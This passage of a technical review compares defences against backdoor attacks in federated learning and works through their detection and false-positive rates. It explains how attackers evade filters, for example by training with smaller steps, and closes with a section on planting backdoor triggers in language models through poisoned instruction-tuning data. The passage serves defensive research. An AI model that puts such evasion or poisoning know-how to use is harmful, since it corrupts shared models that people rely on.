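A round counts as suspicious if the server found such a split, had to readmit clients, failed one of its checks or raised any spectral flag. The server then takes the median of the accepted updates for each parameter instead of averaging them. If three clients change a parameter by 0.1, 0.2 and 5, the median is 0.2, while the average is about 1.8. The server also leaves its history unchanged so that updates from an undetected attacker aren't used in later comparisons.

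### Results against six attacks

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and ran for 200 rounds, with ten of the 100 clients taking part in each round and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9. All figures in the table except the number of malicious clients are percentages. Backdoor accuracy is the average over the last 100 rounds, and the rates for accepted and rejected updates cover the whole run. Trimmed mean averages each parameter after removing the highest and lowest values.

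| Attack | Malicious clients per round | Backdoor accuracy, FedMAST | Malicious updates accepted | False positive rate | Backdoor accuracy, other defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | 1 | 2.63 | 3.50 | 16.28 | Trimmed mean 85.72 |
| Neurotoxin | 1 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 10.44 | Trimmed mean 94.37 |
| BC-Layers | 1 | 1.01 | 0.00 | 15.44 | Multi-Krum 99.97 |
| LGA | 3 | 1.61 | 7.73 | 23.75 | AlignIns 100.00, FLAME 94.69 |
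| DBA | 4 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 4.23 | AlignIns 90.17, FLAME 89.52 |
| 3DFed | 3 | 1.17 | 0.00 | 9.82 | AlignIns 99.01, FLAME 85.34 |

FedMAST stopped all six backdoors and caught every malicious update in four of the six tests. Main-task accuracy was between 94.0% and 95.8%. In a seventh test, against an attacker who knew the method, it rejected every malicious update and kept backdoor accuracy at 0.95%, with a false positive rate of 14.65%. Under the same attack, backdoor accuracy was 26.23% with FLAME and 98.70% with AlignIns.

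The main drawback is that the server rejects some honest clients. It sorted all ten clients correctly in only 21% of the attacked rounds under constrain-and-scale and 9% under LGA.

The attack partly explains the low false positive rate under DBA. The published percentages fit a run with 25 attack-free rounds, 175 attacked rounds and 55 wrongly rejected updates. FedMAST sorted every client correctly in 173 of the attacked rounds, so the other two can account for at most 12 of those errors. The remaining 43 or more must come from the attack-free rounds. Each of those rounds had ten honest clients sending one update each, so the false positive rate without an attack was at least 17%. This is probably because the thresholds depend on the round's own clients, so the least typical honest clients stand out when there is no attacker.

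As its containment step, the server used the median instead of the average in 56% to 100% of attacked rounds, depending on the attack. Detection alone therefore does not explain the low backdoor accuracy. The paper has no test in which the server filters clients but always averages the rest.

Running FedMAST took little extra time. The full training run grew from 98.5 to 107.4 minutes, or about 2.7 seconds per round.

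### How much the spectral score matters

LGA provides the best evidence for keeping a client history. Subramanian and colleagues removed or changed parts of FedMAST and measured the effect during the attack:

| Version | Backdoor accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FedMAST | 1.18% | 99.67% | 23.00% |
| No spectral drift score | 24.14% | 29.63% | 24.97% |
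| Spectral features added to the structural features | 25.91% | 23.87% | 23.65% |
| Spectral features per round, without signs | 22.74% | 34.57% | 28.53% |
| No history | 5.70% | 67.49% | 18.17% |

Without the spectral score, the true positive rate fell from 99.67% to 29.63%. Computing the same features without signs and separately for each round helped very little, so the information is mainly in the steady direction of the shift. For 3DFed, by contrast, the spectral score flagged none of the updates and each of the other three scores flagged all of them, so neither kind of evidence would have been enough for both attacks.

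The exact size of the difference under LGA is less certain. The rates for the four reduced versions all fit a total of 243 malicious updates, or three per round from round 20 to round 100. The rate for the full version doesn't fit that total, so its test apparently covered a different number of rounds. A longer test would favour FedMAST, because the spectral flag cannot work until clients have appeared five times. In the main LGA run, the full version had a true positive rate of 92.27%, which is still three times the rate without the spectral score.

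Any spectral flag makes the server use the median, so removing the spectral score removes a trigger for the median as well as a detector. This could account for part of the rise in backdoor accuracy, though not for the drop in the true positive rate.

### A favourable starting point

In all the main CIFAR-10 tests, FedMAST started with statistics from 50 earlier attack-free rounds. A real operator may not have a period known to be clean, and an attacker present from the beginning could influence what the server later treats as normal.

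Subramanian and colleagues tested one cold start, with constrain-and-scale running from round 1 and no stored history. The server accepted the malicious updates in its two warm-up rounds, and backdoor accuracy reached about 20%. It rejected all 98 later malicious updates. This is encouraging, but the structural features detect constrain-and-scale easily, so a cold start under LGA would have been a harder test.

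Subramanian and colleagues compared FedMAST with few other defences and chose different ones for different attacks. Under constrain-and-scale and Neurotoxin, they compared it only with trimmed mean. AlignIns, which had stopped Neurotoxin in its designers' tests, would have been a more demanding comparison. Under BC-Layers, they compared it only with Multi-Krum, which kept five of the ten clients in each round. With one attacker, that setting alone forces Multi-Krum to reject at least four of the nine honest clients.

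FedMAST cites Multi-metrics but doesn't compare against it, or against MESAS. Its results therefore don't show whether 28 features and a client history work better than three metrics in a single round. Multi-metrics would have been easy to add, and LGA would have been an especially useful test for it.

The published margins of error measure variation between rounds of a single run, not between repeated runs. Main-task accuracy is also surprisingly high for a network with only about 0.27 million parameters. In the FedSurrogate tests, a full-size ResNet-18 trained without a defense reached only about 92% on CIFAR-10, even with IID data. A well-trained starting model might explain the difference, but the paper does not discuss this possibility.

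The defence weakened gradually as the number of attackers increased. Under LGA, backdoor accuracy was 1.27% with one attacker among the ten clients, 3.14% with three and 8.15% with five. With five attackers, it was 14.32% in the last round, so a longer attack might have raised it further. More uneven data had little effect on backdoor accuracy, which stayed between 1.74% and 2.21% for Dirichlet parameters from 0.3 to 0.7, but the false positive rate rose to between 24% and 29%.

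FedMAST also withstood LGA on the handwritten characters of EMNIST, where backdoor accuracy was 0.22%. All of these tests used images.

### The same honest clients are rejected repeatedly

FedMAST's average false positive rate across its six main tests was 13.5%, but the rate varied widely between clients. Five clients had a rate of 69.2% and accounted for 33.2% of the wrongful rejections, although they made up only 6.5% of honest appearances. The rate for the other honest clients works out at about 9.6%.

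In an LGA test with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3, the server rejected five honest clients 83% of the time and the others 19% of the time. Subramanian and colleagues checked whether these five had unusual data. The most common class made up 43.3% of the five clients' data, compared with 45.9% overall, so their mix of classes was ordinary. Something else about their images or their training must have made their updates resemble an attack. Operators therefore could not have used the class mix to predict which honest clients would be rejected most often.

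Using a client's history can make the problem persist. FedMAST's momentum score carries earlier suspicion of a client into later rankings. Its rolling history includes only accepted updates that look low-risk, so clients that the server usually rejects have little influence on what it treats as normal. Subramanian and colleagues suggest calibrating the defence for each client but have not tested this.

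Main-task accuracy fell only slightly in that LGA test, from 95.74% before the attack to 95.26% in the last round. With 100 clients and ten classes, other clients can supply similar data. This is much less likely in a small federation of hospitals, where stable identifiers are also easiest to provide.

In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) measured the effect on real medical data from separate institutions. The November 2026 study covers eight aggregation rules, including Krum and the median that FedMAST uses in suspicious rounds, but not FedMAST itself. In one dataset, six centres contributed images of skin lesions, and the largest held 53.4% of the training images. With no attacker present, the median cut that centre's influence to 48% of an equal share. Krum never selected the centre, and balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over the classes, fell from 49.6% with equal-weight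 averaging to 23.2% with Krum.

In the heart-disease data, the median discounted the smallest of four hospitals, which had 30 training records, to 49% of an equal share. Malkani concludes that the unweighted rules discount whichever institution sends the most atypical updates, regardless of its size. This would affect FedMAST at two stages, since the filter may reject an unusual hospital and the median may discount one that passes.

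Excluding an institution can make the model less accurate for that institution's patients. When Malkani trained without one centre and tested the model on that centre's patients, accuracy was up to 42.0 points lower in the skin-lesion data and up to 34.4 points lower in the heart-disease data. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between inclusivity and robustness, because filtering outliers may discard minority perspectives.

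### FedSurrogate: replacing the suspect layers

FedSurrogate, which Abacha and colleagues published in May 2026, reduces the cost of false positives by repairing suspicious updates instead of discarding them.

The server first selects the five layers in which the clients' updates differ most, measured by the average cosine distance over all pairs of clients. It then groups the clients by their changes in those layers, provisionally trusts the largest group, and treats the rest as suspects.

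In a second check, the server compares each client's update with the average update in a fixed set of layers and averages the score over the rounds. It then removes outliers from the trusted group and readmits suspects whose average score looks harmless. Readmitting these clients gave the largest single improvement in main-task accuracy, 1.56 points on CIFAR-10.

The paper is inconsistent about what this score means. The text describes high scores as typical of honest clients, but the algorithm readmits suspects with low scores and removes trusted clients with very high ones. The algorithm may still work as intended in these tests because the score tends to be high for clients that moved further than average in the common direction, and the attackers trained for five passes while honest clients trained for two. If that is the reason, an attacker who trained for only two passes would be harder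 to detect.

For each remaining suspect, the server finds the most similar trusted client and copies that client's values for the five layers into the suspect's model, leaving the other layers unchanged. The repaired model enters the average with a weight of 0.3, while rescued clients have a weight of 0.7 and trusted clients a weight of 1. An honest client that the server flags by mistake therefore still contributes. If four of 20 clients are repaired and the rest are trusted, the four together make up 7% of the average instead of 20%.

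A real attacker also keeps most of its layers, so this approach works only if the backdoor depends on the layers that the server replaced.

Abacha and colleagues tested FedMAST with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. All clients took part in every round. The table gives the range of results across the centralised backdoor, DBA and Neurotoxin attacks.

| Dataset | Backdoor accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate |
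|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.08–0.11% | 99.5–100% | 1.1–1.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.14–0.18% | 99.8–100% | 1.1–1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.59–2.06% | 99.0–99.8% | 5.2–9.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.18–0.31% | 98.8–99.8% | 2.3–7.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the BC-Layers attack raised the false positive rate to 16.4% and lowered the true positive rate to 95.5%, although backdoor accuracy was only 1.08%. The claim that false positives stay below 10% therefore holds for the three main attacks but not for BC-Layers.

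FedSurrogate and FedMAST had similar false positive rates for honest clients on CIFAR-10. The rates were 5.2% for FedSurrogate and 4.23% for FedMAST under DBA, 8.3% and 10.44% under Neurotoxin, and 16.4% and 15.44% under BC-Layers. The test conditions differ, so small gaps mean little. The clearer difference is that FedMAST excludes a flagged client, while FedSurrogate keeps part of its update.

FedSurrogate also needs a larger honest majority than its threat model suggests. Backdoor accuracy stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% malicious clients, but reached 15.32% at 40% and 74.94% at 45%.

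### Allowing for unusual class mixes

Another way to protect unusual clients is to work out what an honest but unusual update should look like. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a type of federated learning that gives more influence to clients the model serves badly. Those clients send larger updates, so a length check could easily mistake them for attackers.

The FUSE server has 20 trusted, labelled examples of each class. It uses them to compute the direction in which each class pushes the model, then approximates each client's update as a weighted sum of these directions, with no negative coefficients. An honest client's update fits well even if its data is an unusual mix, such as 90% trucks and 10% ships. A sign-flipped update generally does not fit, because it would need negative coefficients. The server rejects updates that are implausibly large or leave a large unexplained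 remainder.

In tests on four datasets, FUSE rejected between 0% and 9.7% of the updates from honest clients with high losses. However, each attacked round had four malicious clients and ten honest ones, and the server's limit on rejections was also four. The published algorithm always rejects as many clients as the limit allows, so in a round without attackers it would reject four of the ten honest clients.

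## What tests by other research groups found

Most of the evidence on these defences comes from groups testing their own method, or testing a rival method to show that their own is better. In December 2025, Ye and colleagues, who had no defence of their own to promote, published tests of nine existing defences under the same conditions. Multi-metrics was among the worst. Xu and colleagues also found that it failed when they compared it with their own defence, AlignIns. Tests of other defences show that detection rates depend strongly on the attacker's settings, the data and the software.

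### Nine defences under the same conditions

The study covers six datasets. Three contain photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10), two contain handwritten characters (EMNIST and FEMNIST), and one contains loan records (LOAN). FEMNIST and LOAN differ naturally between clients, because handwriting varies from writer to writer and each of the 51 LOAN clients holds the records of one US state. Ye and colleagues created differences in the other datasets by giving each client only two or three classes, drawing class shares from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1 or 0.5, adding image noise of varying strength, or giving clients different numbers of examples.

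Of the 100 clients, 30 were malicious and ran the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) with 20% of their data poisoned. By default, the server selected 25 clients per round, so a round had seven or eight attackers on average. With random selection, attackers would outnumber honest clients in only about 0.7% of rounds, so attackers being in the majority cannot explain the failures.

A defence counted as successful if it reduced backdoor accuracy to below 20% and lowered main-task accuracy by no more than three points compared with FedAvg. This generally required a true positive rate above 95%. At that rate, the server still lets through about one malicious update every three rounds.

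A defence that fails against DBA can still stop a more advanced attack. In tests by Xu and colleagues on non-IID CIFAR-10, DBA reached 42% to 64% backdoor accuracy against FoolsGold, while the more advanced Neurotoxin attack stayed below 4%. This is evidence against the reason Ye and colleagues gave for using only DBA in their main tests, which was that a defence that fails against DBA will do even worse against more advanced attacks.

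### Multi-metrics failed in most settings

On non-IID data, Multi-metrics had a low true positive rate, and backdoor accuracy generally exceeded 90%. Ye and colleagues also describe its performance as unstable. Multi-metrics failed on LOAN, where its designers had reported a backdoor accuracy of 0%. Only FoolsGold and a defence called FL-Defender met the criterion for success on that dataset. On CINIC-10, where the designers had reported 4.59%, nearly every defence failed in nearly every setting.

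Backdoor accuracy with Multi-metrics remained high even when Ye and colleagues made the attack more aggressive, which usually makes attackers easier to find. They raised the poisoned share of the attackers' data from 10% to 50% and, in separate tests, the attackers' local training from one pass to nine. Several other defences improved. They conclude that differences in the clients' data change the updates far more than the backdoor does.

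They give two reasons for the failure, both about how the method combines and uses its measurements. One is that Multi-metrics adds up each client's differences from all the others, which discards information about which others it resembles. FLAME and FreqFed, which did better, keep a separate distance for every pair of clients.

Adding up each client's differences from the others can hide a group of attackers with identical values. Suppose, in an invented round with 25 clients, that 17 honest clients have updates with lengths of 1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 2.6, while eight attackers all have a length of 1.8. Each attacker's differences add up to 7.2, and only the honest client at 1.8 has a sum as low. The honest client at 1.0 has a sum of 20. On this metric, the attackers look like the most normal clients. The separate differences would show that the eight attackers have exactly the same length,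 which is suspicious when lengths otherwise vary.

Multi-metrics compares only three numbers per client, though Ye and colleagues write as if it measured distances between whole updates. The loss is therefore greater than their explanation suggests, because two updates that point in opposite directions can have the same three numbers before the server adds anything up.

They also criticize keeping a fixed number of clients as too simple. This rule works only if the score separates attackers from honest clients very well, and the operator has no good way to choose the number.

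The fixed number also affects what a true positive rate means. If the server keeps 30% of the clients, the setting that worked best in the original tests, removing the rest at random would catch about 70% of the attackers. A lower rate at that setting would mean the score ranks attackers as more normal than honest clients. The description of the experiments doesn't give the fraction the server kept, so it is unclear whether the score was uninformative or misleading.

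### The attack load does not explain the difference

The original paper reported backdoor accuracies below 10% for CIFAR-10. The number of attackers could explain only some of the differences from Ye and colleagues' results, because they used many more attackers than some of the original tests but not others. The table compares the conditions of the CIFAR-10 tests, including those of Xu and colleagues.

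| | Original semantic tests | Original DBA test | Ye and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients per round | 10 | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Malicious share of all updates | 1% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Local training passes, attacker and honest client | 5 and 2 | 6 and 2 | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |

The new results do not contradict the semantic tests, in which a single attacker took part in every tenth round. A defence can stop that attack and still fail when almost a third of all updates are malicious.

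The DBA results seem to conflict. Huang and colleagues used a larger share of attackers than either later group and also divided the data unevenly, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The smaller share of attackers in the later tests should have made DBA easier to defend against.

Training time is a more plausible explanation, though it cannot be the whole explanation either. In the original DBA test, attackers trained three times as long as honest clients, which makes their updates longer and easier to notice. Xu and colleagues had every client train for two passes over its data. But Multi-metrics also failed when Ye and colleagues trained attackers for nine passes and honest clients for three.

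One or both groups may also have reimplemented the method incorrectly. The original paper contradicts itself on whether the server should keep the clients with high or low scores, and a server that followed the wrong passage would keep the outliers. This would produce a low true positive rate and a high backdoor accuracy, but there is no evidence that either group made this mistake.

### Other published results for Multi-metrics

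Xu and colleagues included Multi-metrics in the main tests of AlignIns, which covered six combinations of attack and poisoning rate. The table summarises backdoor accuracy across these six. The averages are again calculated from the individual results, because the published average for Multi-metrics on non-IID CIFAR-10, 63.12%, does not match them.

| Dataset | FedAvg, average | Multi-metrics, average | Multi-metrics, lowest and highest |
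|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 61.7% | 61.1% | 41.19% and 93.88% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 60.2% | 73.5% | 43.69% and 98.86% |
| CIFAR-100, IID | 97.5% | 99.3% | 98.48% and 99.87% |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID | 98.9% | 99.8% | 99.65% and 99.94% |

On IID CIFAR-10, Multi-metrics did about as well as no defence, so uneven data cannot be the only cause of its failures. On non-IID CIFAR-10, attacks were more successful with Multi-metrics than with no defence in five of the six cases. Under Neurotoxin with 30% poisoned data, it raised backdoor accuracy from 42.29% to 85.58%. The server probably dropped honest clients at a higher rate than attackers.

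The results without an attack also suggest that the server rejected useful honest updates. Multi-metrics lowered main-task accuracy by 0.3 points on IID CIFAR-10 and 1.0 point on IID CIFAR-100, but by about three points on the non-IID version of each. Rejecting clients that held data the others lacked would explain the larger drops.

Multi-metrics also failed on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection of small photographs, where backdoor accuracy reached 97.01% under the BadNet attack and 90.85% under the Neurotoxin attack. Multi-metrics took 4.02 seconds per round, compared with 0.13 for AlignIns.

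True and false positive rates would help explain why these results are so much worse than the original ones. Xu and colleagues report neither for Multi-metrics. Ye and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10, and the low true positive rate shows that the problem was mostly a failure to detect malicious clients.

### Better defences also broke down

FLAME, FreqFed and FLShield did best in the comparison by Ye and colleagues. FreqFed works much like FLAME but first converts each update into frequency components, much as image compression does. In FLShield, clients test one another's models on their own data and report the change in loss for each class. The table shows where each of the other eight defences failed. It is based on the paper's discussion, which draws mainly on CIFAR-10 results.

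| Defence | What it compares | Where it failed | Backdoor accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Distances between clients' models | Dirichlet 0.1 | 91.87% |
| FreqFed | Distances between updates converted to frequencies | Dirichlet 0.1 | 93.45% |
| FLShield | Loss on other clients' data | Dirichlet 0.1, and two classes per client | Above 93% |
| FLDetector | Predicted and actual updates | Dirichlet 0.1 | 96.3% |
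| FoolsGold | Similarity between clients' last layers | Uneven class mixes | Above 92% |
| FL-Defender | Distances between clients' last layers | Uneven class mixes | Above 95% |
| CrowdGuard | Activations on other clients' data | Uneven class mixes, unequal numbers of examples | Above 90% |
| FLTrust | A client's update and one the server trains on clean data | Most non-IID settings | Above 92% |

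FLTrust's true positive rate was typically between 45% and 55%, even though its server has trusted data. An honest client also looks suspicious if its data have a different mix of classes from the trusted data.

Uneven class mixes across clients weakened the defences most, while image noise made almost no difference. Most defences succeeded on FEMNIST, where handwriting varies between clients but the task is easy. Defences failed more often on harder tasks. FLShield failed on CINIC-10 even with IID data, and replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-34 or ResNet-50 made defences fail more often on CIFAR-10. Ye and colleagues explain that honest clients' updates agree less when the task is difficult, so a backdoor stands out less.

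To find where the best defences stop working, they gradually made the clients' class mixes more uneven. On CIFAR-10, FLAME failed once the Dirichlet parameter fell below about 0.4. Many published tests use values of 0.5 or 0.9, where FLAME can still work. Success at one of these values is weak evidence that a defence will work in a federation where some clients have almost no examples of certain classes.

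### When an honest client behaves like an attacker

In the most extreme test, the single-class case, each honest client and each edge-case attacker taught the model one label for all its data. Because the clients' data did not overlap, no honest client could check whether another client's labels were correct.

Only FoolsGold stopped this attack. The malicious clients drew their images from the same source, so their updates were very similar, while the honest clients' updates differed greatly from one another. An attacker could probably avoid detection by adding random noise to each update.

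Two other defences, FLDetector and FLShield, rated malicious clients better than honest ones. The honest clients' updates conflicted, so the global model struggled to learn from them and learned from the more consistent malicious updates instead. As a result, FLDetector, which treats hard-to-predict updates as suspicious, could predict malicious updates better than honest ones. In FLShield, malicious models scored better because they had very low losses on other malicious clients' data.

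Ye and colleagues conclude that filtering updates before aggregation cannot reliably protect federated learning. They expect better metrics or clustering to help only marginally, because honest and malicious clients can become indistinguishable. They add that an update from a few passes of training carries little information, and that even one missed update can contaminate the model that every client starts from in the next round.

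The practical warning is justified, but the general claim is stronger than the evidence supports. FoolsGold's success in the single-class test shows that the server could still find a difference between malicious and honest clients' updates, although an adaptive attacker might remove it. Several defences also worked with moderately uneven data, and the study recommends FLAME, FreqFed and FLShield for such cases. The tests covered nine defences, but not MESAS, SignGuard or AlignIns. They used a standard setting for each attack, with the same trigger and target label throughout.

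As an alternative, they suggest personalised federated learning, in which each client keeps some layers private or retrains the shared model on its own data. Malicious updates then never reach honest clients' private layers, and local retraining may gradually erase a backdoor. They did not test this approach.

### An attacker can change the detection rate from 100% to zero

Li and Dai show in *BackdoorIndicator* that a single detection rate can be misleading. They tested FLAME on CIFAR-10 with ten of 100 clients per round, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.2 and one malicious client, which used an ordinary pixel trigger. They varied only the attacker's learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Honest clients used a rate of 0.05.

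| Attacker's learning rate | Backdoor accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 83.0% | 0.0% | 44.2% |
| 0.025 | 88.1% | 1.6% | 44.0% |
| 0.04 | 90.8% | 38.8% | 40.1% |
| 0.055 | 13.0% | 100.0% | 33.6% |

FLAME caught every attacker at the highest learning rate and none at the lowest, so testing only the highest rate would make it look more reliable than it is. The attacker did not need to know anything about FLAME, because training with smaller steps brought the malicious update closer to the honest ones. The backdoor still worked because the server missed the attacker in every round, and the small changes accumulated in the model.

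The false positive rates imply that, in a round with one attacker and nine honest clients, FLAME rejected about four clients at every learning rate, although it has no setting for the fraction to reject. At a learning rate of 0.01 it rejected four honest clients, and at 0.055 it rejected the attacker and three honest ones. FLAME accepts a cluster only if it contains more than half of the clients, so with ten clients it can reject at most four in this way. It apparently came close to that limit in every round.

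The same pattern appears in the FedSurrogate tests, in which Abacha and colleagues also measured detection rates for competing defences. The table gives the range across the centralised backdoor, DBA and Neurotoxin attacks, with four attackers among 20 clients.

| Defence | True positive rate, CIFAR-10 | False positive rate, CIFAR-10 | True positive rate, CIFAR-100 | False positive rate, CIFAR-100 |
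|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 99.8–100% | 31.9% | 100% | 31.9% |
| FoolsGold | 58.0–99.3% | 32.5–42.1% | 77.0–99.8% | 1.0–21.8% |
| AlignIns | 30.5–35.0% | 40.3–42.2% | 95.8–100% | 6.2–28.9% |
| FLShield | 12.0–12.5% | 5.4–9.3% | 25.8–33.3% | 1.1–5.9% |

FLAME rejected all four attackers and about five of the 16 honest clients, again the most its cluster rule allows. Its false positive rate was between 31.4% and 32.0% in all 12 combinations of dataset and attack, so the data and the attack apparently had little effect on how many clients it rejected.

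In its designers' tests, AlignIns held backdoor accuracy below 3% on non-IID CIFAR-10. Abacha and colleagues tested it with the same Dirichlet parameter, number of clients and share of attackers. Their share of poisoned data was also the same as in half of the original tests. They measured backdoor accuracy of 87.76% under the centralised backdoor and 93.23% under Neurotoxin, and AlignIns flagged honest clients more often than malicious ones. Their attackers trained for five passes instead of two, which should have made them easier to find. The network and the trigger also differed, but neither paper shows which change mattered.

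FLShield also did far worse than in the tests by Ye and colleagues, who recommend it for moderately uneven data. On CIFAR-10, it caught about one in eight malicious updates.

The paper that exposed the weakness of Multi-metrics also introduced a defence, which failed in the next group's tests. A defence's designers usually know its code well and tune its settings carefully, while other groups may use settings that do not suit their data. A single poor baseline result is therefore weak evidence against a method. The evidence against Multi-metrics is stronger because two groups found that it failed across several datasets.

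### Different set-ups and faulty code

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a common test platform for backdoor attacks and defences, lists many reasons why published results do not match. Papers use Dirichlet parameters of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9. In some tests an attacker appears once and scales up its update, in others it appears at fixed intervals, and in others all attackers take part in every round for a while. Some researchers give all malicious clients the same data and others do not. Papers rarely discuss this choice, but it strongly affects attacks that manipulate the training process.

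Dao and colleagues also found errors in published code. Most attacks add the trigger after the software has normalised the image, although a real attacker would have to change the image before that step. The official code of A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger, allows pixel values that no normalised image could contain, and the attack became much weaker once they corrected this. The code of another attack, 3DFed, contains a faulty version of DeepSight, a defence that 3DFed was supposed to beat. The fault makes it much harder for DeepSight to detect malicious updates.

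Even when a test is correct, its results may not hold on other data. In *When Does Trust Help?*, which deals with network intrusions, defences that weight clients by trust reduced the success of a strong backdoor from 99.9% to between 40% and 59% on one dataset, but the same trigger defeated every method on another. The paper also reports a failed attempt to transfer a published defence, P4P, to its own tests, and cautions that results in this area are hard to reproduce without the original code.

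### More attackers matter more than a split trigger

Ye and colleagues based most of their tests on DBA, which many defence papers treat as especially stealthy. In November 2026, Lian and colleagues showed that its reported advantage comes mainly from the number of attackers. The original DBA study compared four clients, each with a piece of the trigger, with one client that had all of it. The four clients also sent more poisoned updates, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of splitting the trigger.

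They separated the effect of having more attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger by adding a group of four attackers who all used the whole trigger. Across 875 training runs, going from one attacker to four or more raised backdoor accuracy in every configuration, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. When they tuned both versions equally, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed backdoor accuracy by −16.5 to +18.5 points. In a version of the original set-up, one attacker who injected the backdoor four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers who injected it once each.

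Splitting the trigger did help the attack when the pieces were in the four corners of the image instead of close together. When attackers trained on a split trigger, a single piece typically worked 86% as well as the whole, compared with 19% when they trained on the whole trigger. The researchers examined 15 defence and attack papers, and none had tested whether single pieces still worked, so part of the backdoor may go undetected even when backdoor accuracy under DBA is low.

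They also tested whether a split trigger helps malicious updates get past a filter. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Four of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server selected ten at random.

| Defence | Malicious updates accepted, whole trigger | Backdoor accuracy | Malicious updates accepted, split trigger | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 5.19% | 9.39% | 3.62% | 3.04% |
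| FLAME | 21.82% | 27.66% | 16.57% | 8.78% |
| FLTrust | 63.54% | 20.56% | 58.16% | 6.62% |

All three defences accepted slightly fewer updates from attackers with a split trigger, so splitting did not make these updates stealthier. The study covers only image triggers made of small patches, and the researchers repeated each configuration five times. They added the corner tests after seeing the main results.

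These results also show that the 95% true positive rate from the tests by Ye and colleagues is not always necessary. FLTrust caught only about 40% of malicious updates, yet backdoor accuracy stayed near or well below 20%. The missed updates had little effect because each round had only 0.4 attackers on average, compared with seven or eight in Ye and colleagues' tests.

Likewise, the weaker original result for Multi-metrics under DBA may be due to the four attackers per round and not to the split trigger.

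### Poisoned data spread over many honest clients

In all these tests, some clients are malicious and the rest have clean data. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied a case with no malicious clients. In federated instruction tuning, clients jointly train a language model to follow instructions. They may use public or crowdsourced examples, and an attacker can plant poisoned examples among them. Honest clients then unknowingly train on the poisoned examples.

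The February 2026 study used ten clients, two question-answering datasets and two language models, Vicuna and Llama 2, with about seven billion parameters each. The trigger was either an ordinary word, "Firstly", or a rare string of letters. When 10% of the training data was poisoned and spread over all the clients, backdoor accuracy was between 92.79% and 99.51%. With only 2% poisoned, it was still above 70%.

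Small amounts of poison are effective because they push every affected client in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues describe such a client's update as a mixture,

$$\Delta_k \approx (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_k^{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Delta_k^{\text{backdoor}} + \varepsilon_k$$

where $\lambda$ is the contribution of the poisoned data and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise. When the server averages the updates, the noise tends to cancel but the backdoor parts add up. For a simple illustration, suppose each of ten clients adds a backdoor component of length 0.1 in the same direction, together with random noise of length 1. The average still has a backdoor component of 0.1, while the noise shrinks to about 0.32. The backdoor is hard to see in any single update but much clearer in the average that becomes the new model.

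To measure this, they take the direction from the average clean update to the average affected update and find the part $P$ of the global update $\Delta$ that lies along it. The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\frac{\|P\|_2^2}{\|\Delta-P\|_2^2}$$

The ratio rose quickly early in training and then declined, because a model that has learned the backdoor has little left to learn from the poisoned examples. Affected clients' updates then look much like clean ones, so a filter has more trouble detecting them. A server could not use the ratio as a defence, since computing it requires knowing which clients are affected.

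Zhao and colleagues then varied the share of clients with poisoned data. Krum and FreqFed kept backdoor accuracy close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients were affected, but both failed once most clients were. FoundationFL, which adds artificial updates before taking a robust average, also failed when most clients were affected, and it gave little protection even when fewer were.

According to the paper's abstract, existing defences are fundamentally ineffective against this threat, but in its own experiments Krum and FreqFed worked well when fewer than 50% of clients were malicious. Those experiments mainly used IID data, which favours both filters. With uneven data, the filters might fail at a lower share of malicious clients.

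Multi-metrics was not among the defences in this study, but it too depends on most clients being clean. If every client has the same small share of poisoned data, the poison shifts all their metrics similarly, so differences between clients are almost useless for detecting it. Using more metrics would not help, because there is no clean majority to compare with. A filter that did identify the affected clients would still exclude honest participants and all their useful data. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest more work on helping clients clean their data before training.
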